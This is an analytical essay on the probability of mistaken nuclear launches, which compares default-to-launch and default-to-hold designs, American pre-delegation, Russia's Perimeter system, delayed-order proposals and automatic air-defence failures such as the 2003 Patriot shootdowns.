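Crises account for about half of the mean risk but very little of the time. The model's inputs are an average yearly crisis probability of 2.7% and an average crisis length of 21.5 days, or about 14 hours of crisis a year. Dividing the 1% crisis risk by the 2.7% chance of a crisis gives a rate of roughly one mistaken launch for every three crises. This rate seems high, though it is only approximate because the published results have one significant digit. It comes partly from the decision times in the 1986 model and partly from an assumption about leaders.

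No American or Russian leader is known to have launched on a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues had very little data for estimating the probability that one would. They used a Bayesian formula for events that have never happened. After *n* opportunities without the event, its average estimated probability is 1 ÷ (n + 2). They found no past opportunities during a crisis, so *n* is 0 and the average estimate is one half. For calm periods they counted one, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which lowers the average estimate to one third.

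Barrett admits in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a 2016 paper for the RAND Corporation, that the record doesn't clearly show that top Russian leaders ever took the rocket for a submarine missile. If the 1995 case were dropped for that reason, the formula's estimate of the chance of a launch in calm periods would rise back to a half. Removing a frightening incident would make leaders look more dangerous, because the model counts it as one occasion on which a leader held fire.

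The same assumption gives a rough estimate of the risk from an automatic response. If both countries had triggers that fired on every alarm serious enough for a missile attack conference, the chance of a launch at that stage would rise to 100%, from a third in calm periods and a half in crises. The mean risk would rise from about 2% a year to about 5%, or one false launch every 20 years. That is about 100 times the earlier example's limit of one in 2,000 years.

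More time to decide would reduce the risk considerably. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the model's median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Keeping both forces off alert half the time would lower it only to 0.5%. These comparisons rest on the same guesses as the totals, but an error in how often crises occur, for example, would affect all three figures similarly.

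### A fault tree for Perimeter

Barrett's 2016 paper also includes a fault tree for Perimeter, the Soviet-built system that can pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker. For a false launch, the system must exist in working order, and Russian leaders must have switched it on because they believe they are in a crisis. Its sensors must register an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow, communications with the command must fail at about the same time, and the officer must let the launch go ahead.

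Barrett attaches no probabilities to the tree, but he gives data that help with one branch. About eight asteroids a year explode with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, and American satellites first recorded one over the Pacific in 1990 as a possible nuclear event. If such explosions are spread evenly over the globe, one would happen within 100 kilometres of Moscow about once in 2,000 years. If the system is switched on for only 14 hours a year, as in the average crisis inputs above, one would happen there while it was on less than once in a million years, even before allowing for the other conditions.

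A nuclear bomb planted by terrorists is harder to dismiss. It would produce a real explosion and could also destroy the communications links, so a single event could meet both of the conditions that are supposed to check each other. An attack by a third country could do the same, and would be more likely during a crisis. Counts of past radar and satellite alarms provide no estimate of how often this would happen.

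Barrett also reports the argument that Perimeter might offset some of the danger, because Russian leaders who trusted it to retaliate after they were dead would feel less pressure to launch on warning. A full estimate would have to subtract the false launches avoided this way from those the system might cause.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a government accepts at most a 1% chance of a false launch in 50 years, which is about one in 5,000 years. If the system receives 100 alarms a year, somewhat below NORAD's average for possible threats, it will have to reject 5,000 alarms over that time. Let *p* be the chance that any one false alarm gets through. The requirement is

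(1 − p)^5,000 ≥ 0.99,

so *p* can be no more than about 0.000002. Only 2 alarms in a million may pass.

Showing that a trigger is this good takes many trials. If it wrongly fires on a share *p* of false alarms, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence. For large *n*, this rate is about 3 ÷ n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. A rate of 2 in a million therefore requires about 1.5 million trials. At 100 alarms a year, collecting them from real life would take 15,000 years.

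| Record without a failure | Highest rate it leaves open, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 threat assessment conferences, none leading to a missile attack conference | 39% of conferences |
| 999 possible threats, none leading to a launch | 0.3% of alarms |
| 60 years, none with a false launch | 5% a year |
| 6,000 alarms (60 years at 100 a year) | 500 in a million |
| 1.5 million alarms | 2 in a million |

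(The first row uses the exact formula, because the shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials.)

Sixty years without a false launch therefore rules out only rates above about 5% a year. A system with a rate just under that would have more than a 90% chance of a false launch over the next 50 years. The true rate could also be far below 5%, even a thousand times lower, and the record would be the same.

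Barrett and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their own model. They found that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war, from 1975 to 2012, would rule out a best estimate above 8% a year. Their mean estimate of 2% is well below that limit, but so is almost any reasonable estimate, and they accept that many readers will find 8% too high to be much of a check.

Simulation could supply the 1.5 million trials in an afternoon, but replaying the 999 possible threats 1,500 times each would mostly test the trigger on the same alarms again. Varying the alarms helps only to the extent that the variations resemble what real faults will produce. The 1.5 million figure also assumes that no trial fails. With one failure, the tester would need about 2.4 million trials in all to support the same claim.

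### Why the next alarms may be different

The calculations so far treat each alarm as a separate draw from a stable source. Real alarms often come in groups, because a broken component keeps producing warnings until somebody fixes it. If alarms came in batches of ten and the trigger handled every alarm in a batch the same way, 1.5 million trials would count as only 150,000, which could not rule out a failure rate of 20 in a million.

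Testing two safeguards separately would avoid the huge number of trials, but it establishes their combined error rate only if their failures are independent. If each wrongly passes one false alarm in 700, independent failures would coincide about 2 times in a million, and each safeguard would need only about 2,100 trials without a failure. But if 1% of the first safeguard's failures came from a fault that also defeated the second, the combined rate would be about 16 in a million, or eight times too high. A few thousand separate tests could easily miss such a fault.

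In a crisis, officers and leaders need less evidence to believe an alarm. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's account, in which NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for high confidence in an alarm. Intelligence would already point towards war in a crisis, so one false report from a satellite or radar could supply the second source. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor, and in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

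A government could arm its trigger only in a crisis, so that the machine had far fewer alarms to judge. With 14 hours of crisis a year and the usual 100 alarms a year, it would face about eight alarms in 50 years. To keep the risk at 1%, it could let through one in 800, which about 2,300 trials without an error would be enough to show. But the trials would have to use alarms from crises, and very few are on record. Alarms would probably also be more frequent in a crisis, because more missiles would be moved and more crews would be tense.

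The clean record also comes from a system in which people could reject a warning, so it gives no direct evidence about a machine that would have acted on its own. Judging such a machine means asking how it would have handled the old alarms, and a trigger that relied on one sensor could have fired in any of the five best-known cases. If it had fired just once in 60 years, its estimated error rate would be about 1.7% a year, more than 80 times the target.

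Sensors have also changed since 1983. Better equipment and procedures may have reduced the number of false alarms, or greater sensitivity may have increased it. Barrett describes American plans to put conventional warheads on long-range missiles as a newer source of confusion. Russian officers could mistake such a missile for a nuclear one even if every sensor worked. The Norwegian rocket posed the same problem in 1995.

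These models can fairly be criticised for deriving a yearly probability from a few old counts and a good deal of judgement. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They approximate Russian procedures by American ones, think their estimate of the chance of a crisis is probably too high, and advise readers to give more weight to the ranges than to particular values. They also note that their median is close to Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year, but this is a weak check because his figure covers every route to nuclear war and they took their crisis rate from his work.

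Hellman defends such estimates in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, arguing that people's views of the risk differ so widely that even an order-of-magnitude estimate would improve the debate. This seems right for a government choosing between a rate of once in 10 years and once in 10,000. Such an estimate doesn't help much with the choice between once in 1,000 years and once in 5,000, and a decision about an automatic trigger might well depend on that difference.

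Podvig (2025) is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known, even though the record is sparse. If he is right, historians already know about most of the near misses, so better archives would have limited value. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of ordinary alarms that officers dismissed, and no such count has been published for Russia or China.

Even a perfect count of false alarms would cover only part of the danger. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, lists 14 ways a nuclear war could begin, including false alarms, deliberate attacks and the escalation of conventional wars. Most of these would remain possible even if the rate of false launches were low, and an automatic trigger could respond to several of them as designed.

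## Nuclear systems in service and what they do when no order comes

Somebody has to judge whether an alarm is real, and that person may not answer. The president may be under anaesthetic, a communications line may have failed on an ordinary day, or a real attack may have killed him. Designers have to choose in advance what their system will do when nobody answers, without knowing which of these will be the reason.

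### The two defaults

Default-to-launch systems (fire unless stopped) and default-to-hold systems (fire only if approved) behave differently only when the responsible person doesn't answer. If he says the attack is real, both fire, and if he says the alarm is false, neither does.

Suppose one serious false alarm occurs every 10 years, and the person misjudges 5% of alarms, real or false. He is unreachable by chance in 10% of false alarms, and in 40% of real attacks because an attack may kill him or cut his communications.

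Under default-to-launch, a false alarm leads to a launch if he is unreachable (10%) or if he answers but wrongly believes the alarm (5% of the other 90%, or 4.5%). Together that is 14.5% of false alarms, or 0.0145 false launches a year. In a real attack, the system fails to retaliate only if he answers and wrongly stops the launch. He answers 60% of the time and makes that mistake in 5% of those cases, so the system fails in 3% of real attacks.

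Under default-to-hold, a false alarm leads to a launch only if he wrongly believes it, which happens with 4.5% of false alarms, or 0.0045 times a year. But there is no retaliation in 43% of attacks, made up of the 40% when he is unreachable and the 3% that he wrongly dismisses.

| If the person is silent | False launches a year | Attacks without retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| The system launches | 0.0145 | 3% |
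| The system holds | 0.0045 | 43% |
| A deputy decides | 0.00495 | 8.8% |

The person's mistakes affect both defaults equally, so the results differ only when he doesn't respond. Default-to-launch secures retaliation in another 40% of attacks but adds one false launch a century, which is 20 times the earlier limit of one added false launch in 2,000 years. To meet that limit, a further test would have to reject at least 19 of every 20 false alarms that nobody answers.

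In this example, silence is four times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm, so it is some evidence of an attack. But if an alarm that has passed every check has a 1% chance of being real, silence raises that chance to only about 4%. A government that wants to act on silence therefore needs other evidence.

It can also pass the decision to someone else. The last row of the table assumes a deputy who can be reached in 90% of cases when the first person can't, and who also errs 5% of the time. This restores most of the retaliation and adds only one false launch in about 2,200 years, just within the ceiling.

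The 5% figure is probably too favourable to the deputy, because an officer who can't reach the president has a reason to think that war has begun. If he believed half of the false alarms that reached him, the total would rise to 0.009 false launches a year, still well below 0.0145. Even for the first person, 5% may be too low if people tend to accept whatever the machine reports.

### American pre-delegation

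American pre-delegation relied on deputies of this kind. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* dates the original authorization to 18 April 1956, when President Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons against air attack under specified conditions. He approved a new authorization on 22 May 1957, which came to cover retaliation too.

According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held authority to launch nuclear weapons at some time between the Eisenhower and Ford presidencies. They think the case for pre-delegation is much stronger for air defence than for retaliation. Defensive weapons have only a short time to work, and they would explode mostly over the United States and Canada, so a mistake would put less pressure on the other side to escalate.

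The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* gives the conditions for retaliating without an order from Washington, though censors have removed much of the text. A nuclear attack on the United States had to have occurred, officers had to confirm it through procedures that the president had approved, and communication with Washington had to be impossible. The authority to retaliate ended as soon as communication resumed. The memorandum made each commander responsible for ensuring that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation".

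The rules varied with the target. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised them for President Johnson in a document that the National Security Archive later obtained. Commanders could fire at incoming bombers, or at submarines about to launch missiles, without consulting the president. If Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States or its forces abroad, commanders had to make every effort to reach him consistent with preserving their command. After an attack on the United States, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to strike Soviet territory if he could not reach the president. A commander overseas could use nuclear weapons only against the attacking forces, unless the United States was also under attack.

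The overseas rule could apply even if the enemy had not used nuclear weapons. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, points out that a conventional assault that overwhelmed American troops in West Germany would have qualified. Eisenhower had doubts about this and tightened the drafts himself. In 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". But he trusted his top generals to stay within their instructions. Feaver and Geers give a reason to question that trust. In 1957 Curtis LeMay, who had built up Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground, although no version of the instructions is known to have allowed that.

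By March 1964 the instructions were code-named Furtherance. The National Security Archive (2018) lists the conditions for an all-out response: a surprise Soviet attack, no contact with the president or his successors, and confirmed nuclear detonations on American territory. Commanders could then attack China, even if it had taken no part, and every country allied with Moscow or Beijing. The instructions excluded only Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow.

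It was also unclear whose silence would count as the absence of an order. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, describes notes of a briefing Johnson received that month. In the notes, authority passed from the president to the vice president and then to the secretary of defense. The United States had no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House came next. A commander who followed the notes might have obeyed the secretary of defense while the Speaker, as the lawful president, was trying to reach him.

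President Johnson changed the instructions in October 1968. According to the *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), taken by the White House aide Tom Johnson, the defense secretary explained that the old orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. He objected that an attack might be accidental or come from only one of them. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the old orders "dangerous." The new orders let commanders choose a limited response against one country and required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

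Johnson's change could have made a false launch much less destructive, but it did not make one less likely. In the earlier formula, the change lowers *k*, the harm of a false launch relative to the harm of an attack, so a government can justify more added false launches. A limited false launch also gives the other side some reason to hold back.

Burr reads the notes as evidence that, until 1968, even a conventional attack would have brought the full response against both countries. Bundy's summary suggests something narrower, at least for attacks on troops overseas. The notes are too brief to settle this. Burr also calls the response nearly automatic, which fairly describes the orders but not the mechanism, since a general still had to act on them. The 1968 instructions passed his authority to another officer if he was unavailable. The arrangement was ultimately default-to-hold, because nothing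 would happen if nobody gave the order.

Pre-delegation was a poor deterrent for much of this time because it was secret. Johnson publicly denied it during the 1964 election campaign, and Burr dates the first published references to the early 1980s. Soviet planners may have guessed that it existed, especially after another head of Strategic Air Command told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers argue that some disclosure helps deterrence, but too much helps an enemy work out how to defeat the system.

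Nobody outside the government knows whether any of the delegated authority to use nuclear weapons survives. Feaver and Geers cite a report that the United States planned to revoke at least some of the provisions in 1976. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that an official refused to comment, but other sources said some elements still existed. Burr wrote in 2012 that the answer was still not on the public record.

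### Coded locks, radio rockets and sealed letters

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a weapon. If nobody sends the code, the weapon stays locked whether or not there is an attack, which makes the link a pure case of default-to-hold.

A lock is different from a code that only proves an order is genuine. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how Soviet units in the early years compared the code in an order with one that the General Staff, the top military command, had distributed in advance. This protected against forged orders but would not have stopped a crew from firing without an order, because the weapons did not yet have blocking devices.

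Pre-delegation works only if someone besides the president has the codes to open the locks. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, claimed that the American and Russian militaries both held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack, although many people believed only the presidents did. If he was right, the locks could stop thieves and rogue crews from using the weapons, but not the high command.

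The Emergency Rocket Communications System was built to deliver launch orders when other communications had failed. From the 1960s until 1991, the US Air Force kept a few missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. A crew would record a launch order and fire the rocket, which would broadcast the order over a huge area to bombers, submarines and missile crews. The rocket had no sensors to judge an attack, and it stayed in its silo unless a person with authority gave an order. The system made an order more likely to get through, but it didn't help if the leader was dead or unwilling to give one.

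Each new British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commander of each missile submarine, with instructions to follow if the prime minister is dead. The exact tests for opening the letter are secret, but they reportedly include a long loss of naval communications and a check on whether the BBC is still broadcasting. The prime minister's options reportedly include ordering the commander to retaliate, hold fire or join an ally's forces, and leaving the decision to the commander.

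So if London goes silent, the crew carries out a decision to launch or hold that the prime minister made in peacetime and nobody else has read. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so even past choices stay unknown. An adversary who sees a 50% chance that the letter orders retaliation, and who expects the submarine to survive, should hold back if a lower chance would be enough to deter him. A prime minister who privately opposes retaliation can therefore write "do not fire" and keep nearly all of the deterrent effect, provided that nobody finds out. But the letter can work only if the crew can fire without a code from ashore.

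### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system combined a rocket that transmitted by radio with a rule for what to do when no order came. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that Colonel Valery Yarynich took over the troubled, "partially automatic" project and made it work, and that Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985.

The system is normally off, and a senior official has to switch it on in a crisis. Blair says the General Staff does this by sending a "fail deadly" message that contains part of the unlock codes. Podvig says the leaders give a preliminary command that authorises a reserve command post to act later. He points out that the threshold for giving this command need not be very high, because it is not a launch order. Leaders might well give it during a false alarm, so the later checks have to be good.

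Once the system is on, seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor for a nuclear explosion, according to Yarynich's account in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* If no explosion occurs, the sequence goes no further.

If the sensors detect a nuclear strike, the system checks whether any line to the General Staff's war room still works. In the most detailed version of this step, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system shuts down if a line works and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, because it treats the leaders as alive and able to decide. If the line is dead, launch authority passes immediately to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, who might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

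The duty crew, which the journalist David Hoffman describes as three officers, then decides whether to launch the command rockets. Blair says the rockets fly for about 30 minutes and send firing signals directly to the missiles below, without any action by the local crews. Podvig agrees that the rockets can bypass every level of command between the top and the individual silos.

In RAND's fault tree, neither a dead communications line nor an explosion is enough on its own to cause a launch. If a single bomb caused both, the crew would be the last safeguard.

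### Whether a person decides to launch

Western accounts in the early 1990s often left out the crew's decision. Blair wrote that only a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic, which would have left the team with nothing to decide. The Independent reported in 1993 that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, had told an American interviewer in 1992 that an automatic system would launch all the missiles even if every command centre was gone.

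Blair's best evidence was a test on 13 November 1984. Soviet officers sent an order from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which passed it to a communications rocket. The rocket relayed it to a missile in Kazakhstan, which took off some 40 minutes later for a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both flights. The test is good evidence that the relay worked without local missile crews, but weak evidence about the decision, because outside observers could not tell whether an officer had approved the order.

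Other Soviet insiders denied that the fully automatic version ever existed. Andrian Danilevich, a senior adviser to the chief of the General Staff, said that the leadership had considered it and found it too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that engineers had designed it and that Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Surikov's account is hard to reconcile with Korobushin's own statement. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who dealt with strategic arms, said the system was operational by the early 1980s but not completely automatic, since somebody had to activate it. His remark leaves open whether the system, once activated, could order a launch without a further human decision.

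Podvig cites Soviet documents, discussed in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (2006), as evidence that the system required a human decision. In the 1980s, Soviet officials considered an automatic mode that they would switch on during a period of threat. They would have told the adversary it was on, to discourage a strike on the leadership. The idea did not win enough support, and according to these documents the system never operated that way. Podvig concludes that somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, even if the leaders were out of contact.

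The evidence favours the view that a person would decide whether to launch. Yarynich, who worked on the system, says so, the documents support him, and by 2007 Blair himself was describing the retaliation as "semi-automatic". But these sources are not fully independent, because Podvig relies on Yarynich's book for much of the command procedure. Podvig also says that nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew had. There is stronger evidence that people were in the bunker than that they could refuse to launch. If an officer's instructions told him to fire once three lights were on, he would have little to decide himself.

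Soviet designers took the "never" side of the dilemma seriously. According to Podvig, they required the chance of an unauthorised launch to be comparable to that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. If that means once in 100,000 years, demonstrating it at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 years of operation without a failure. The requirement also doesn't cover an authorised launch that follows a false alarm.

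Podvig notes that the Soviet Union made no attempt to explain its command procedures to the United States, and this secrecy limited Perimeter's value as a deterrent. Yarynich saw a separate benefit, which Barrett also reports. A leader who trusted the system could wait instead of acting immediately.

### What is known about Perimeter today

Sergey Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that the Perimeter system existed and was on duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, worried that it might become ineffective after the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Sirena-M rockets at Yurya, which probably carry transmitters, suggest that at least the relay is still in service in 2026.

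The Moscow Times (2020) reported in November that Vladimir Putin had urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however modern it already was. He was speaking about command systems in general, so his remark is weak evidence about Perimeter. In the summer of 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who replied that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's threat does not show how the equipment works.

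None of these statements establishes whether the sensors still work, who can switch the system on, or what orders the duty crew has. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* finds Perimeter very similar to the American rocket system, apart from the unsettled question of automation. The table therefore gives Perimeter two rows.

| Arrangement | Who acts | On what evidence | What silence leads to |
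|---|---|---|---|
| American pre-delegation | A senior commander | A confirmed nuclear attack and no contact with the president | The commander may decide |
| Permissive action links | Whoever has the code | The code alone | The weapon stays locked |
| American radio rockets | A crew with an order | A valid order | The rocket stays in its silo |
| Letters of last resort | The submarine commander | A long loss of contact and other checks | The letter takes effect |
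| Perimeter, by Yarynich's account | The duty crew | Nuclear explosions and a dead line, once switched on | The crew may decide |
| Perimeter, by Blair's account of 1993 | The equipment and a small team | Nuclear explosions and a dead line, once switched on | The system orders a launch |

No government is known to have built a nuclear system that launches solely because no order comes. Only Perimeter, as Blair describes it, launches by default, and it does so only after explosions have occurred.

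### Vetoes, recall and delayed orders

A government could give a person a fixed time to veto a launch. Its length matters because contact usually returns after a false alarm, when nothing has destroyed the communication lines. Suppose that after three hours the person is still unreachable in only 1% of false alarms, but in the same 40% of real attacks. Default-to-launch with a three-hour veto then produces about 0.006 false launches a year and fails to retaliate in 3% of attacks. That is nearly as safe as default-to-hold and as sure to retaliate as immediate default-to-launch.

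If an alarm started with a 1% chance of being real, even three hours of silence would raise that chance to only about 29%. An intruder who cut the lines for long enough during a false alarm could cause a nuclear launch without having any nuclear weapons. The design also works only for weapons that can survive the wait. For missiles in silos, the veto would have to expire before the incoming warheads arrived, which would leave little time to restore contact.

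Bomber crews can turn back after takeoff, but a president can't recall a ballistic missile. Engineers could fit missiles with a radio-controlled charge, much like those that range officers use to destroy test missiles that go off course. Being able to stop a missile after launch would seem to offer both speed and safety, but there would be perhaps 25 minutes to destroy a land-based missile and about 10 to destroy a submarine missile.

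The objection to fitting missiles with destruct charges is that an enemy who stole the destruct code could destroy the entire retaliation in flight. A different code for each missile would limit the damage from one theft, but operators would then have to send hundreds of commands in a few minutes. The other side would also see the launch and might fire back before the missiles blew up. A destruct charge would help most after the mistaken launch of one or two missiles, when the other side has more reason to wait.

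Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, proposes a delay between the president's order and the launch. Winnefeld, an admiral who had commanded NORAD, saw in many exercises that presidents would probably be unsure what to do in the few minutes available. He thinks this could lead to disaster if the president failed to answer a real attack or responded to a false one. Under his "decide under attack" option, the president could order a response that would begin a few hours later. The president would cancel it if no warheads arrived, and the forces would carry it out if the president died in the attack.

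Submarines, bombers already in the air, and any surviving land-based missiles would carry out the order. The president could still order an immediate launch if he was certain. Winnefeld adds that a president who survived a real attack could change the response as he learned more.

This could cause a false launch only if a false warning and a presidential order coincided with the loss of the whole command system, or with the loss of the president when no successor was available. Winnefeld calls the odds minuscule. Suppose serious false alarms come once every 10 years and the president gives a delayed order in half of them. If the chance of then losing contact with every possible decision-maker is one in 1,000, a false launch would occur on average once every 20,000 years. If the chance is one in 100, it would occur once every 2,000 years, which is already at the earlier ceiling. The events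 may also not be independent. Winnefeld mentions that a cyberattack could produce a false warning, and the same intruder might disable the channel for cancelling the order.

He insists that the decision would not be automatic, unlike in the system that Russia reportedly has. That is true of the first decision, but for the next few hours the response would go ahead unless somebody stopped it, which is default-to-launch. Unlike with a machine, a president would have deliberately chosen this default in a particular crisis.

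The risks depend on where the order is held during the delay, which Winnefeld doesn't specify. If submarine crews received the order at once and held it for several hours, a cancellation would have to reach every crew. With eight submarines at sea and a 1% chance that each misses the message, there is about an 8% chance that at least one fires. If a command post held the order instead, the president would need to reach only that post to cancel it, but the post would have to survive the attack to send the order.

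Winnefeld argues that bombers, which the president can already recall, are not enough because they are a small part of the force and rarely on alert, and nobody can guarantee their survival or communications. He would keep silo missiles, even though an attack would probably destroy them before a delayed response, as insurance against a technical failure in the other weapons and to allow an immediate response. But a president who wanted to launch those missiles before losing them would still have only minutes to decide.

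A delayed order may also be too easy to give. A president who would never launch on a doubtful warning might well approve a launch he expects to cancel, so more false alarms would lead to an order. Winnefeld wants adversaries to know about the option, because otherwise it can't deter them, but they would then also know they had a few hours to forge a cancellation.

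## Automatic air defence and counter-fire in the field

Conventional forces have used default-to-launch systems in combat for decades. A warship's last-ditch gun shoots at an incoming missile unless a sailor stops it, because no sailor could approve the shot in time. Such systems have fired often enough to leave a record of mistakes, some of them fatal.

The price of a mistake depends mostly on what the system shoots at.

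| What the response hits | Time to decide | What a false alarm destroys | Chance that somebody fires back |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incoming shell, rocket or missile | A fraction of a second to a minute or so | Ammunition, and sometimes whatever is near the line of fire | Low |
| An aircraft | One to several minutes | The crew and any passengers | Low if it belongs to an ally, higher if not |
| The launcher that fired | Minutes, before it moves | Whoever is at the computed position | High |
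| Targets beyond the launcher | Hours or days | Whatever commanders have put on the list | Highest |

Time is shortest in the first row, where a mistake usually does the least harm. If a missile is ten seconds from a ship, a crew that waits for better evidence loses the ship. Artillery that fires back at a mortar can't stop the bomb that revealed the mortar, so a delay of a few minutes loses only the chance to hit the mortar before it moves or fires again. Firing the artillery wrongly also does much more harm than firing the ship's gun wrongly, so by the earlier rule for setting a threshold, the artillery should require much stronger evidence.

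Return fire also carries a greater risk of escalation than interception does. Shooting down a rocket destroys only something the other side has already fired, but return fire lands on the other side's territory and may kill people there, and their government may want to retaliate.

### Shooting down munitions

The American Phalanx gun, which many navies use, has its own radar and computer. In automatic mode it searches for fast objects approaching the ship, tracks them and fires at them. Trophy, an Israeli system for tanks, fires a burst of metal into the path of an anti-tank rocket within a fraction of a second. The metal can hit soldiers walking beside the tank, which is the main danger of a false alarm.

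Rocket interceptors have a little more time. Israel's Iron Dome predicts where each rocket will land and can ignore those heading for open ground. Patriot, the American air and missile defence system, makes a similar prediction. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a military spokeswoman as saying that Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 did not fire at six missiles because of where they were going to fall. The same kind of check showed that an alarm set off by the moon at Thule in 1960 was false.

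False alarms at this level have mostly done little harm. In March 2018 Iron Dome launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released as a decoy, and a few rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody died in either case. A Japanese destroyer came closer to killing someone in a 1996 exercise, when its Phalanx shot down the American aircraft towing the practice target and both crew members ejected.

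One missed attack did far more harm than all of these. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, traces the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a patch but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

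### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot also has to deal with aircraft, most of which may be friendly. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes. It holds fire by default in semi-automatic mode and launches by default in automatic mode.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A mistaken shot would have mattered little there. At lower altitudes, a computer can mistake many other objects for a missile. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use the automatic mode. Hawley thinks the 1991 war made the Army overconfident. He warned against the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

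In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were used to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine that threatened defended areas. The batteries fired at all nine and probably destroyed every one, and no missile caused damage or death. But some 60 batteries were also monitoring about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

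Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot's software classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's signal. The programmers had set broad criteria to cover such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent towards the airfield.

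The battery sent a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without setting off a cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler query that every coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor, although the loss of power might have prevented a reply to either query, which would make it a common-cause failure.

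The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed. But their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American finding that the crew had followed their rules.

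It is less clear how much the crew decided. The British summary says that they launched the missile, while Hawley blames both of that war's shootdowns on reliance on the automatic mode. Perhaps the crew simply let an engagement go ahead. (The summary also says that the battery was operating "autonomously", but this means that it had no direct link of its own to headquarters.)

Commanders quickly responded by putting the launchers on standby while leaving the batteries in automatic mode, so that somebody would take a second look before anything fired. This precaution helped to cause the next shootdown, on 2 April. By Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order removed the last barrier to firing, and the first available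 launcher destroyed an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Other accounts put more weight on people's actions. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command found that a battery had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that the coordination centre had then designated its flight path as a missile track. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, though the official summary did not identify those procedures. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the recommendation was unfair and attributes it to hindsight.

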